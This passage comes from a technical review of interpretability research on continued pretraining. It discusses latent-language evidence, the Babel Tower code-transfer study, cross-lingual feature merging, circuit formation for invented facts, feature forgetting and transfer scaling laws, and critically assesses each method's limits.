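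On exam questions in ten non-English languages, the logit lens showed far more English than the other methods. In the third quarter of Llama 3.1's layers, it still showed a strong English signal where the region method already favoured the language of the question. Bayazit and colleagues had no independent way to tell which method was right, and each alternative to the logit lens has its own bias. The tuned lens may skew towards the language of the final output, and the region method may detect traces of the input language that the model no longer uses.

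If a model did its work in a latent language, switching between latent languages should make it less accurate. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested this by adding distracting text in English, Japanese or Chinese to prompts and comparing how unsteady the latent language was from layer to layer with accuracy on questions about countries and cultures. When the questions and distracting text were both in English, the correlation between unsteadiness and accuracy was −0.97 in LLM-jp-3, as expected, but +0.98 in Gemma 3. Although each correlation is based on only five amounts of distracting text, the reversal suggests that a model doesn't always need a steady latent language to do well.

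### Moving activations from one prompt to another

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, changed vectors in the middle layers and observed the output. They worked mainly with the base version of Gemma 3 4B and used sentences that it translated well in one language direction and badly in another. For each sentence, they ran both prompts, copied the last token's vector from the successful prompt into the failing one at a single layer, and let the model continue. As a control, they copied the vector from a successful translation of a different sentence.

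In one group of tests, the successful prompt asked for English and the failing one asked for another language. The table shows how much closer the output moved to the correct English translation, on a version of the ChrF scale:

| Layer at which the vector was copied | Same sentence | Different sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 17 | 36.1 | 31.8 |

At layer 16, the vector from any successful prompt made the model switch to English, so that vector encoded the output language but nothing useful about the sentence. The source sentence mattered only from layer 17 onward. A reading comprehension test also pointed to layer 17 for content. Copying the vector from a language in which the model answered correctly gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Vectors from a different question never did much better than guessing.

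The choice of a specific non-English language took effect only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, where an English signal came first, then content, then the final language.

English in the middle layers affects what the model writes, so it is not just an artefact of the vocabulary. But it looks more like a default output language than the language in which the model works out its answer, because the same English signal works for every sentence and arrives separately from the content. The experiment covers only vectors at the last position of the prompt, so the model could still process earlier words in a more English-like form.

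### Shared circuits without a dominant language

If sharing between languages depended on English, a model trained without English should show less sharing. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They trained another model on equal parts of only the other four languages.

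They analysed the models with cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the output of a feed-forward block from the block's input. In the cross-layer version, a feature in one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers, which makes it easier to trace a circuit from feature to feature. The team scored each feature by the entropy of its activity across languages, as LAPE does for neurons, but here a high score means the feature is active in many languages.

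In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output, whatever the share of English, even in the model without English, where they peaked in layers 5 and 6. Circuits for simple sentences, such as one listing the four seasons, also ran through features that several languages shared. A 4-layer model didn't show the rise and fall, so the pattern may require some depth.

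As the share of English grew, the overlap between other languages' features and those of English rose from 77% to 84%. English can therefore make a shared space more English-like without being the reason it exists, which fits Wendler and colleagues' original interpretation.

Harrasse and colleagues then trained the same base model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and adjusted its transcoder to each resulting model. Features changed most in the last layers, where they became better at raising the probability of words in the chosen language. Features in the middle layers changed less. This experiment is closer to continued pretraining than the rest of the study, although the base model had already learned all three languages.

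### The Babel Tower hypothesis

The strongest case for a second system comes from programming languages. In *The Rise and Down of Babel Tower*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) took a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose only programming language was Python and trained it further on PHP, C#, Go or C++, in separate runs of 50,000 steps. The corpora ranged from 11 billion tokens for Go to 28 billion for C++. The researchers also mixed in 100 million tokens of Python, about 0.4% of the PHP run's corpus, to track the model's Python scores.

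They tested the model on HumanEval, a set of about 160 short programming problems, and used three measures to check whether it still depended on Python.

One measure counts correct answers that seem to need Python knowledge. The team also had models trained only on PHP or only on C#. Let P be the problems that the Python model solves and the PHP-only model doesn't, and C the problems that the model under study solves in PHP:

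share needing Python = |P ∩ C| / |C|

If the model solves 40 problems in PHP and 10 of them are in P, the share is 25%.

Another measure is the working language, Chen and colleagues' name for the latent language of a code model. Programming languages have many words in common, so they looked for functions that do the same job under different names. For instance, the function that returns the length of a list is "len" in Python and "count" in PHP. When the model was about to write "count", they used the logit lens to see which name appeared in the middle layers. If "len" appears 30 times and "count" 10 times, Python's share is 75%.

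The last measure is the number of language-specific neurons, which they selected with LAPE and call language transferring neurons. They reasoned that a model working through Python needs many of these neurons to turn Python knowledge into PHP, while a model with its own PHP system needs few.

For PHP and C#, the results fell into three stages:

| Stage | Score in the new language | Correct answers needing Python | Working language | Neurons for the new language |
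|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Rises quickly | Many | Mostly Python | Many |
| Transition | Falls | Fewer | Shifts to the new language | Fewer |
| Stabilisation | Levels off | Almost none | Mostly the new language | Fewest |

Chen and colleagues named their explanation after the biblical story of Babel, in which one shared language splits into many. In their account, a model first writes PHP with its Python system and then gradually builds a PHP system. Surprisingly, during the transition the model gets worse at solving PHP problems even as it sees more PHP. Its own PHP system seems to have been a worse basis for these problems than its Python system.

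C++ was an exception. The model depended less on Python for it and reached its best C++ score in the last stage. Corpus size can't be the whole reason, since PHP had nearly as much text. The type of code may matter more. Much public PHP code builds web pages, while C++ is popular for algorithmic puzzles like those in HumanEval. If so, PHP scores may have fallen partly because the model lost problem-solving skills that PHP text rarely exercises.

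#### Varying the share of PHP

Chen and colleagues also trained the Python model on mixtures of the 11-billion-token Python corpus and 1, 2, 5, 10 or 23 billion tokens of PHP, so PHP made up between 8% and 68% of the mixture. More PHP led to a larger share of PHP in the middle layers and fewer PHP neurons at the end of training. As the amount of PHP increased, the PHP score rose and then fell.

To predict the best mixture, they used the training loss ℓ as a stand-in for the size of the Python system:

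Python's share ≈ (ℓ − β) / (α − β)

Here α is the loss near the start of further training and β is the lowest loss reached. The researchers found the step with the best score in the original run, calculated Python's share at that step, and chose a corpus with the same share of Python tokens. For PHP, they used 5 billion tokens alongside 11 billion Python tokens, so Python made up 11/16, or 69%, of the corpus. The formula assumes that loss falls only because the new system replaces the old one, but any kind of learning lowers the loss.

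They then trained models from scratch on all five languages, with either the full corpus or a version that cut PHP to 5 billion tokens and C# to 10 billion. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems solved:

| Language | 1.3B, full corpus | 1.3B, less PHP and C# | 6.7B, full corpus | 6.7B, less PHP and C# |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 28.7 | 32.9 | 47.0 | 48.2 |
| PHP | 24.2 | 26.1 | 38.5 | 41.6 |
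| C# | 23.4 | 29.8 | 39.2 | 44.9 |
| Go | 21.4 | 16.9 | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| C++ | 27.4 | 27.4 | 40.2 | 43.9 |

Both models got better at PHP and C# when trained on less text in those languages. The total amount of training stayed the same, so they were also trained on about 37% more Python, Go and C++, assuming the runs drew on each corpus in proportion to its size. The result shows that much of the ability to solve problems in PHP comes from other languages, but not that a separate PHP system had been getting in the way.

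### A second system, or a converted one?

The evidence for the inner part of the hypothesis is weaker than the evidence from the score curves. The working-language measure uses only 50 prompts per language, ten for each of five functions, to judge whether a model is "working in" Python or PHP. The names of five common functions may also behave differently from the rest of a language. Training on PHP makes "count" more likely almost everywhere, and the lens could detect this even if the model still solved the problem the same way.

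Chen and colleagues also excluded the last five layers but kept the early ones, where the lens is least reliable. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose a script, instead used only the last ten layers because earlier readings can be poorly calibrated. Even in those layers, it treated the readings as evidence of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

The neuron counts have a different weakness. If the team kept a fixed percentage of all neurons, as LAPE studies usually do, the rise in Python neurons may only result from the fall in PHP ones. PHP could also have lost neurons because it had become the model's default language. Harrasse and colleagues found that dominant languages have fewer features that are active on most of their text, perhaps because the model treats a dominant language as the default.

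The measures also can't show whether the model built a second system or converted the first. With Python at 0.4% of the data, training put little pressure on the model to keep a Python system. Chen and colleagues describe the process as turning a Python model into a PHP model, with the share of the Python system falling from 100% to 0%. Training could have done this by retuning the old circuits for PHP. As the model came to resemble one trained only on PHP, it would stop solving problems that such a model can't solve, whether its circuits were new or retuned.

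The mixtures with 8% to 68% PHP are better evidence because they kept Python in the data. But the evidence about the models' internals still comes from the lens and the neuron counts. To show that a model has two systems, researchers would need to disable the components it uses to solve problems in Python and find that it can still solve the same problems in PHP.

### Languages that merge during pretraining

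Studies of multilingual pretraining from scratch have found change in the opposite direction. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) examined checkpoints of BLOOM, a family of models trained on dozens of languages at once. After 1,000 steps, a probe could easily identify the input language from any layer of the smallest model. After 400,000 steps, probing accuracy had dropped to 57% in the first layer and had also fallen in the middle layers, but it remained high in the last layers.

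They also looked for neurons that respond to particular concepts. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they ranked neurons separately in every language by how well their activity predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. Early in training, different languages mostly had different top neurons. By the end, an average pair of languages shared about a sixth of their top 500, and the overlap was greatest in the middle layers.

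In the clearest demonstration, Riemenschneider and Frank used only Spanish text to find the 500 neurons most associated with earthquakes, then steered the model by holding those neurons at their typical values while it wrote without a prompt. At training step 10,000, it wrote about earthquakes, mostly in Spanish. At step 400,000, it still wrote about earthquakes, but mostly in English. By then, the neurons encoded the concept but no longer the language. With no language specified, the model defaulted to English, much as Gemma did when Qian and Scherrer gave it a vector without content.

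In their crosscoder study of training checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues found a similar trend in a BLOOM model with about a billion parameters. After 6 billion tokens, the model had a feature that responded to the main verb of a sentence, but only in English. Later, the model relied more on features that worked across languages, such as one for the Spanish and French "que", the English "who" and their Arabic counterpart.

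The merging was uneven and incomplete. For subject-verb agreement, the overlap in important features among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese dipped at 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its earlier level by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic kept more features of their own, and most of the features Hindi shared with other languages involved punctuation.

### Why the two kinds of study disagree

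Model size doesn't explain the difference. Riemenschneider and Frank found merging in BLOOM models with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters, and the Python model's 1.3 billion falls between the two. They attribute merging to limited capacity, which forces a model to store a concept once instead of many times. If they are right, a small code model should have been especially likely to merge concepts.

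Shared vocabulary doesn't explain the separation either. Python and PHP have many tokens in common, so they should have been less likely to separate than Spanish and Hindi.

The models' different starting points explain why BLOOM handled languages separately early in training while the code model reused its Python system for PHP, but they don't explain what happened later. When BLOOM's training began, it had no working system for any language that it could reuse for the others, so it first learned each language from that language's own text. The Python model began with a complete system, and using it was the quickest way to write PHP.

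The training data better explains the later stages. BLOOM went on seeing all its languages, so a shared mechanism lowered the loss on all of them and used less capacity than separate copies. In the PHP run, keeping what was useful for Python rarely lowered the loss. The experiment with different amounts of PHP supports this explanation, because the model's final state varied with the mixture.

Constant exposure to two languages isn't always enough, however. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) trained models with 360 million parameters on two languages from scratch and tested whether invented facts learned in one were available in the other. In its most striking experiment, the two "languages" were both English, but each had its own set of tokens:

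| Training set-up | Transfer of facts |
|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% |
| Two copies of English, separate embeddings | −2.6% |
| Two copies, same starting embeddings | 78.6% |
| Two copies, embeddings partly tied (50%) | 82.7% |
| Two copies, embeddings almost fully tied (99.9%) | 99.0% |

On this scale, values near zero mean no transfer and values near 100% mean nearly complete transfer. The two copies had identical grammar and meaning, but the model learned the facts separately unless something linked the embeddings. In vocabulary extension, initializing new tokens from the vectors of old ones may therefore affect whether the model can use what it already knows in the new language, as well as how fast it learns.

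### Evidence from natural languages

Chen and colleagues left natural languages to future work, and evidence from CPT in those languages only partly matches their account. The Japanese in Swallow's middle layers resembles the start of their transition stage. But Swallow's Japanese scores were still rising after 100 billion tokens, whereas PHP scores in a run on a smaller corpus began to fall much earlier. English also remained the stronger latent language when Swallow produced French or Chinese.

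The fall in PHP scores most closely resembles Gemma's loss of reading comprehension. Ahuja and Blevins recovered most of that loss by restoring the original middle layers, which were evidently better for this task than the new ones, as Python was for HumanEval. But the loss barely appeared in their other runs, and we can't tell from restoring layers whether the model had stopped relying on English.

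Qian and Scherrer's method would allow a more direct test. Researchers could save checkpoints during continued pretraining on Japanese and, at each checkpoint, copy the middle-layer vector for an English question into the Japanese version of the same question. If the model kept processing Japanese through the shared system, the answer should transfer as well at the end of training as at the beginning. If it formed a separate Japanese system, the transfer should get worse during training, even as the model's Japanese improved.

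## What forms when the new data brings a new domain or new facts?

A new language mostly gives a model new words for things it has already learned. A new domain also brings content that wasn't in the base model's training data, so something new has to form. Suppose a model is trained on the statement that Liora Shane Driscoll, an invented person, majors in agronomy. It has to store the link between her name and agronomy, and it may also need new features, such as one that represents her. It also needs a way to retrieve the link when prompted, which could be the procedure it already uses for real people. A stored fact alone isn't a new mechanism, because existing mechanisms may be able to use it.

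### Stored text and usable facts

Continued pretraining can make a model store passages word for word. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) compared Llama 2 with Meditron 7B, a version trained further on medical text. When prompted with 50 tokens from clinical guidelines, Meditron reproduced a 30-token stretch of the original in 10.48% of cases, compared with 1.23% for Llama 2. The difference was much smaller for full-text research articles, with Meditron at 0.25% and Llama 2 at 0.18%.

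A model can also become much better at predicting medical text without gaining facts it can use. In *MedLLM* (2026), the perplexity of a 100-million-parameter model on medical text halved in the first 10,000 steps of further training. The model then answered 27.9% of four-option medical exam questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A model this small may fail such questions for other reasons, but the result is consistent with Doll and colleagues' larger German models, which seemed to learn the style of medical text before its content.

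### Features that persist and features that disappear

Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, ran an early test of how a new domain affects a model's features. They trained a one-layer transformer on equal amounts of English text and Python code, then trained one copy further on the programming language Lua and another on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained a separate SAE with 16,384 features for each model. A base-model feature counted as persisting if its activations had a correlation above 80% with those of some feature in a later model.

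Only 959 features, or 6%, persisted in at least one of the two later models, and many of these were generic. Of the features that persisted through both the Lua training and a later merge of the two models, 20% tracked punctuation and 5% tracked indentation or line breaks.

One feature that clearly survived further training responds to variable assignment, such as the equals sign in "x = 5". Horn and Elliott found it in every model, with an average correlation of 85% between versions. It remained even after training on children's stories, where it had no use.

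A feature for Python's error-handling clauses, which begin with the keyword "except", had no match in the Lua model. The closest candidate correlated with it at only 41%. It still responded to "except", but it was about seven times as active on other tokens. It may be the old feature in a broader role, in which case the feature was repurposed rather than lost.

#### How much of the turnover is real?

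Horn and Elliott did not control for the differences between SAEs trained on the same model. At the 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found for an unchanged small model, about 6,900 of the 16,384 features would have had a match, far more than 959. Horn and Elliott also used ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than the type that gave the 42% figure. On this comparison, most of the turnover would come from changes in the model rather than differences between SAEs.

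Other differences between the studies make the comparison unreliable. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs agree more the longer they train, and they trained theirs on 8 billion tokens, while Horn and Elliott used 15 million. Horn and Elliott also trained each SAE on a different mixture of text, so the Lua model's SAE had to use part of its dictionary for Lua. The two studies also used different rules to match features. Training a second SAE on the base model would have provided the missing baseline.

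Horn and Elliott made the merged model by interpolating between the weights of the Lua and TinyStories models. Its SAE contained 729 features that had appeared during the further training. Separately trained SAEs found these features in two models, so they are unlikely to be artifacts of a single SAE. But the base model could already have had them, because its own SAE could have missed them.

Gerasimov and colleagues have since found a way to make such comparisons more reliable. They pooled the features of several SAEs trained on GPT-2, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often. After brief training, this dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and contained few unstable features. If researchers first built such a dictionary for the base model, a missing match in the later model would be stronger evidence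 of a real change.

Even a reliable count for a one-layer model would be weak evidence about deep models. The single layer feeds straight into the output, so any change in the text to be predicted affects it directly. Tran and colleagues could exchange half the parameters of deep models with almost no loss in performance, but a one-layer model has no middle layers that training could leave unchanged.

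### Teaching a model fifty thousand biographies

*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) studies how models retrieve new facts. Ou, Yao and colleagues made up a birth date, city, university, field of study and employer for each of 50,000 people, then used sentence templates to turn these details into biographies. Each person appeared between 1 and 27 times, and the corpus had 10 million tokens. They trained four models on it for 7 to 25 passes. At successive checkpoints, they used a refined form of edge attribution to trace the circuit that completes sentences such as "Liora Shane Driscoll majors in the field of".

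#### Known names and invented names

The team gave a fifth of the people the names of celebrities from Wikipedia and invented names for the rest. The models learned new details about the celebrities faster. This is probably because a model already has a representation of a celebrity's name and can attach a new detail to it, but must first build a representation of an invented name. However, the team made the invented names by combining first, middle and last names from fixed lists, so the models also had to tell apart many people whose names partly matched.

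Ou and colleagues also traced one circuit using people who appeared only once in the corpus and another using people who appeared more than five times. The two circuits did about equally well when tested on the frequent people, but even the circuit traced with frequent people did poorly on the rare ones. The models therefore seem to retrieve facts about both groups in much the same way, but store the facts about rare people less well.

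#### From formation to optimisation

Ou and colleagues measured how evenly importance is spread over the connections of a circuit. They took the entropy of the connections' shares of the total importance, which is low when a few connections dominate. In all four models, entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly after a turning point:

| Model | Connections in the model | Connections kept in the circuit | Turning point |
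|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,491 | 8,000 (25%) | Pass 7 of 25 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 231,877 | 20,000 (9%) | Pass 4 of 15 |
| TinyLlama | 742,996 | 50,000 (7%) | Pass 1 of 10 |
| Phi-1.5 | 886,597 | 50,000 (6%) | Pass 1 of 7 |

The circuits also grew more similar to the final circuit, quickly before the turning point and more slowly after it. Ou and colleagues call these phases formation and optimisation. In their account, the model first establishes which connections to use and then improves the computations inside them.

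They tested this in GPT-2 Small by taking the circuit's wiring at four checkpoints: the start, just before the turning point, just after it and the end. They then applied each wiring to the model at every checkpoint, using that checkpoint's weights. None of the four wirings improved during formation, and all improved during optimisation. By the end, the two later wirings did 54% better on average than the two earlier ones.

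The gap suggests that training established connections the earlier circuits lacked. But even the connections chosen at the start of training, before the model knew any of the facts, worked better once the weights had improved, so they could perform part of the task.

#### A circuit for facts the model doesn't know

The tracing method always returns a circuit because it keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring connections. It returns 8,000 connections even before training, when GPT-2 cannot predict what Driscoll studies. The team chose this number so that the circuit keeps over 70% of the full model's performance, but that percentage means little when the full model's performance is close to zero.

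Part of the formation phase could therefore be a measurement artifact. When a model doesn't know a fact, no connection matters much, so importance is spread widely and the ranking of connections is partly noise. Once the model has stored the fact, the connections that retrieve it stand out and the entropy falls. This would happen whether training built those connections or the model already used them for real people. It could also explain some of the 54% gap, since an early circuit chosen partly by noise would leave out useful connections that already existed. To check this, the team would have had to trace the base model's circuit for real facts, such as where a celebrity lives, and test that circuit on the invented ones.

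#### Later layers before earlier ones

Ou and colleagues also studied two kinds of attention head at the last position of the prompt. Mover heads attend mainly to the person's name and move details about that person to the last position. Relation heads attend mainly to words such as "majors in" and make fields of study in general more likely as answers. During formation, mover heads increased from almost none and relation heads became rarer, mostly in the middle and later layers. The circuits' connections also shifted from the lower layers to these layers. After the turning point, the logit lens began to show the correct answer there too.

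Ou and colleagues concluded that circuits develop from deep to shallow. The later layers first learn to extract details from a name, and the earlier layers then learn to supply richer information about the person. They inferred the second step because performance kept rising after the wiring had settled, and earlier research had located information about people in the lower feed-forward blocks. They didn't freeze or replace those blocks to check.

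The rise in mover heads has the same weakness as the circuits. A head counts as a mover head only if the name contributes at least ten times as much as the relation words to the head's effect on the answer. A head that already retrieves facts about real people could fail this test on Driscoll simply because the model has nothing stored under that name.

When the team later trained GPT-2 Small on a new set of biographies, more than 60% of the circuit's connections changed, even though the task had the same form. Changed connections are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a new procedure. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced forgetting and brought old connections back into use.

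### New concepts that compete with each other

In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) extended this approach from single facts to concepts and to models of up to 8 billion parameters. They took facts about 1,000 real concepts, such as that a dog can run, and replaced the concepts' names with invented ones. They trained a model on these facts, then on invented biographies to make it forget the facts. For each concept, they traced one circuit that handles all its facts.

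Denser circuits, meaning those with a larger share of the possible connections between their parts, were associated with both stronger learning and stronger forgetting. In GPT-2 Large, the rank correlations were 0.45 and 0.46, compared with almost zero for random circuits. In the three other models, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.42. These correlations are moderate and leave most of the variation between concepts unexplained.

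Concepts that a model learned more strongly also lost more later, but this result is partly built into the measures. If s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the model's scores for the correct answer before training, after learning and after the biographies, then

learning = s₁ − s₀

forgetting = s₁ − s₂

Both contain s₁, so anything that happens to raise it increases both.

Yao and colleagues also trained each concept together with 100 others that were closely, moderately or barely related to it. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer afterwards:

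| Model | Closely related | Moderately related | Barely related |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.575 | 0.672 | 0.759 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.754 | 0.811 | 0.877 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.781 | 0.846 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.881 |

Related concepts interfered with each other even when their descriptions shared no words. Their circuits also overlapped more, which suggests that the concepts competed for the same components. These concepts were all new, so the model had to learn to tell them apart while it was learning them. A celebrity's name already has a distinct representation, which may explain why Ou and colleagues found instead that a link to existing knowledge helps.

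The order of training mattered too. A model that first learned which concepts are subtypes of others later scored 64% higher on synonyms and antonyms than one that first learned biographies. Across 20 such pairs of knowledge types, the first type tended to help more when the second type's circuit was less like the one that formed after biographies (a rank correlation of −0.76). The circuit that forms evidently depends on what the model learned before. But Yao and colleagues didn't compare the second type's circuit with the first type's, so the model may have reused the earlier circuit or built a different one.

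They also used circuit density to choose which old facts to replay. In GPT-2 Large, at a 1% replay ratio, accuracy on the old facts was 22% when they replayed the concepts with the densest circuits and 12% when they chose at random. Density correlates with strong learning, so replaying the best-known facts might have worked as well. Comparing the two methods would show whether the circuits add any information.

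### What happens to the old features

A feature that disappears from a dictionary could have suffered several kinds of damage. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting as the result of two changes to a feature's vector, rotation and a change in length. They measure how cleanly a layer represents feature i, with vector vᵢ, by its allocated capacity:

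Cᵢ = (vᵢ · vᵢ)² / Σⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)²

The sum covers all the features in the layer, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Suppose a layer has only two features, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.5 between them. Each then has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If the first feature shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.0625), or 0.5.

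A feature can therefore lose capacity by rotating towards others (overlap) or by shrinking (fading), and later layers can't recover what it has lost. It can also keep its capacity but move, so that later layers read it along the wrong direction. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment, and in principle training can repair it by adjusting the later layers. *A Deafening Silence* describes a failure of this kind, the loss of English words at the output.

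Masip and colleagues derived which features are at risk in a simplified model that reads features directly. A feature that is inactive on the new data receives no gradient, so it stays as it was unless it fades through weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The features most at risk are active on the new data but relate differently to the answer there. This fits Horn and Elliott's two examples, although neither study tested the connection. Children's stories would rarely activate a feature for variable assignment, while Lua code resembles Python and could activate the error-handling feature in the wrong places.

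In its only test on a practical network, the team trained a vision transformer on ten classes of small photographs, two at a time, and tracked its features with a crosscoder. Important features shrank after the model began training on new classes, but their overlap changed little. The researchers then rebuilt the classifier for each old pair of classes from the features' new directions, which would have restored accuracy if misalignment had been the only problem. Accuracy recovered for the first pair but only marginally for the others, so the shrinking seems to have caused most of the drop in accuracy. Earlier layers gained capacity over the same period.

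These results may not carry over to language models. A language model predicts the next token throughout CPT, whereas the vision model had a separate classifier for each pair of classes. Masip and colleagues also measured fading by the lengths of crosscoder vectors, but Minder and colleagues showed that a sparsity penalty can shrink these vectors even when the feature is still present.

### Models trained further on medicine and law

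Very few studies have looked inside models trained further on billions of tokens of medicine, law, mathematics or code, and most work on such models measures only their performance. For instance, *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (Stammbach, 2026) continued pretraining ModernBERT, a masked-word model, on all US court opinions. The model improved on every dataset connected with those opinions and outperformed models trained from scratch on legal text. The base model had evidently learned something useful for legal text, but the scores can't show which mechanisms carried over.

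A biomedical study comes closest to filling the gap. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, started from a French masked-word model with 22 layers and 150 million parameters, whose original training data had no biomedical sources. They trained it on 10 billion tokens of French medical text with next-token prediction and then on another billion with the original masked-word objective. In two further runs, they froze a group of layers during the first phase only. The scores are averages over eight medical tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100:

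| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 56.7 |
| Masked-word training throughout | 58.9 |
| Next-token training first | 61.6 |
| The same with layers 0–7 frozen in the first phase | 59.3 |
| The same with layers 8–14 frozen in the first phase | 61.2 |

With the middle layers frozen for 10 of the 11 billion tokens, the model still gained 4.5 of the 4.9 points. Freezing the early layers removed nearly half of the full gain. The pattern resembles the one for reading a new language.

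But the early layers didn't contain the whole benefit. When Touchent and de la Clergerie copied them from the better model into the model that had masked-word training throughout, the score on one diagnosis task fell by about a point. Copying the middle layers closed 35% of the gap between the two models. As with the layer swaps in Gemma, layers that had trained together worked poorly with layers from another model. The study was designed to compare two training objectives, so they didn't check whether the early layers had gained new features or retuned old ones.

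Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, looked at individual components in a larger model. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data, on two tasks: choosing the right definition of a medical term, and judging whether a word is jargon in its context. They calculated how much each attention head and feed-forward block contributed directly to the answer.

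The same four components were the most accurate in both models on the definition task. Removing its top 20 components reduced either model to guessing, and removing the other model's top 20 worked about as well. UltraMedical mainly gave more weight to components that favour the answer "jargon". Of the 368 words that it misjudged and the general model got right, 367 were ordinary words it took for jargon. Its accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.1% when Keng and Sun learned new weightings that almost switched off two of the components favouring "jargon". The general model also had nine components that helped it recognise jargon in both medicine and materials science, so at least some of this ability didn't depend on medical fine-tuning.

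This is a clear example of a model reusing old components with new settings, but it is weak evidence about what learning a domain requires. UltraMedical scored 2 and 6 percentage points below the general model on the two tasks, so it showed no new ability that might have needed a new mechanism. Keng and Sun also acknowledge that measuring direct contributions misses any reorganisation in which one component works through another.

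### What small synthetic studies can stand in for

There is little evidence from large runs, so much of what we know comes from studies of invented facts. The base model can't have known these facts beforehand, which is almost impossible to guarantee for real medical or legal text. Researchers can also set how often each fact appears. This makes the studies a reasonable guide to how a model stores simple facts and how quickly it learns to retrieve them.

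The biography experiments are a poor guide to whether a new domain creates new procedures. The base models could already complete sentences about where people live or work, so they had little need for a second way of doing it. A medical or legal corpus also contains facts that depend on one another and arguments with several steps. The biography experiments were smaller, too. Ou and colleagues repeated 10 million tokens up to 25 times, while Swallow was trained on about 100 billion. The code models that Chen and colleagues trained are closer in scale, but their measures couldn't distinguish a new system from an existing one that had been converted.

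Mathematics would be a better test, because a model has to learn methods as well as facts. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed layers one by one from base models and from versions that had gone through instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning. The same layers were critical for mathematics in all of them, and removing one lowered accuracy by up to 80%. Factual recall had no such critical layers. But none of these versions came from continued pretraining, and a layer that was already critical could take on a new method without changing how the layers rank in importance.

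## How do the amount of data, the mixture and spare capacity affect the answer?

The code model that seemed to form a second system received far more new data, relative to its original training, than the models that learned natural languages. The amount of data may therefore affect whether a model reuses old mechanisms or builds new ones.

### Does the new data have to outweigh the old?

The table compares Swallow with the OLMoE run by Khandelwal and colleagues and the PHP run by Chen and colleagues.

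| Model | Original data | New data | New data as a multiple of the original | Result inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, seven languages | about 5,000B | 35B | 0.007 | Languages grew further apart mainly in the last layers |
| Swallow, Japanese | 2,000B | about 100B | 0.05 | English and Japanese words both appeared in the middle layers |
| Python model, PHP | 11B | 23B | 2.1 | PHP largely replaced Python in the middle layers |

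Signs of a separate system appear only where the new data outweighs the old, but the three runs differ in too many other ways to establish a rule. The PHP run included almost no Python, whereas Swallow and OLMoE continued to train on a fair amount of English. The evidence also differs, because routing records and the logit lens measure different things. The amount of training depends on how many times a model goes through its corpus, as well as on the corpus's size. The PHP run had 50,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each. If each sequence had 1,024 tokens, the usual length for GPT-2 models, the model processed about 52 billion tokens and went through the PHP corpus more than twice.

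Comparing mixtures within the code study is fairer, because the model and the measures stayed the same while the amount of PHP rose from 0.09 to 2.1 times that of Python. PHP's share of the middle layers grew gradually over this range, which suggests that a higher ratio shifts the balance between the two languages rather than triggering a new system once PHP overtakes Python. But the number of training steps was fixed, so every extra PHP token replaced a Python token. The experiment can't separate the effect of more PHP from that of less Python.

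### How much new data the old training replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much a model gains from its earlier training. They trained transformers of many sizes on Python code, some from random weights and some after pretraining on 24 billion characters of English text. For each pretrained model, they calculated how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python data is scarce, it follows a simple formula:

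D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python in the further training and N is the number of parameters, not counting embeddings. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. For a model with 100 million parameters and 10 million characters of Python, the formula gives about 380 million characters, or 38 times the Python data. With 100 million characters of Python, it gives about 570 million, or 5.7 times the Python data. So the more new data there is, the less the earlier training adds relative to it.

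A model would need less data whether it ran Python through its English circuits or quickly rebuilt those circuits into something else, so we can't tell from the saving in data which of these happened.

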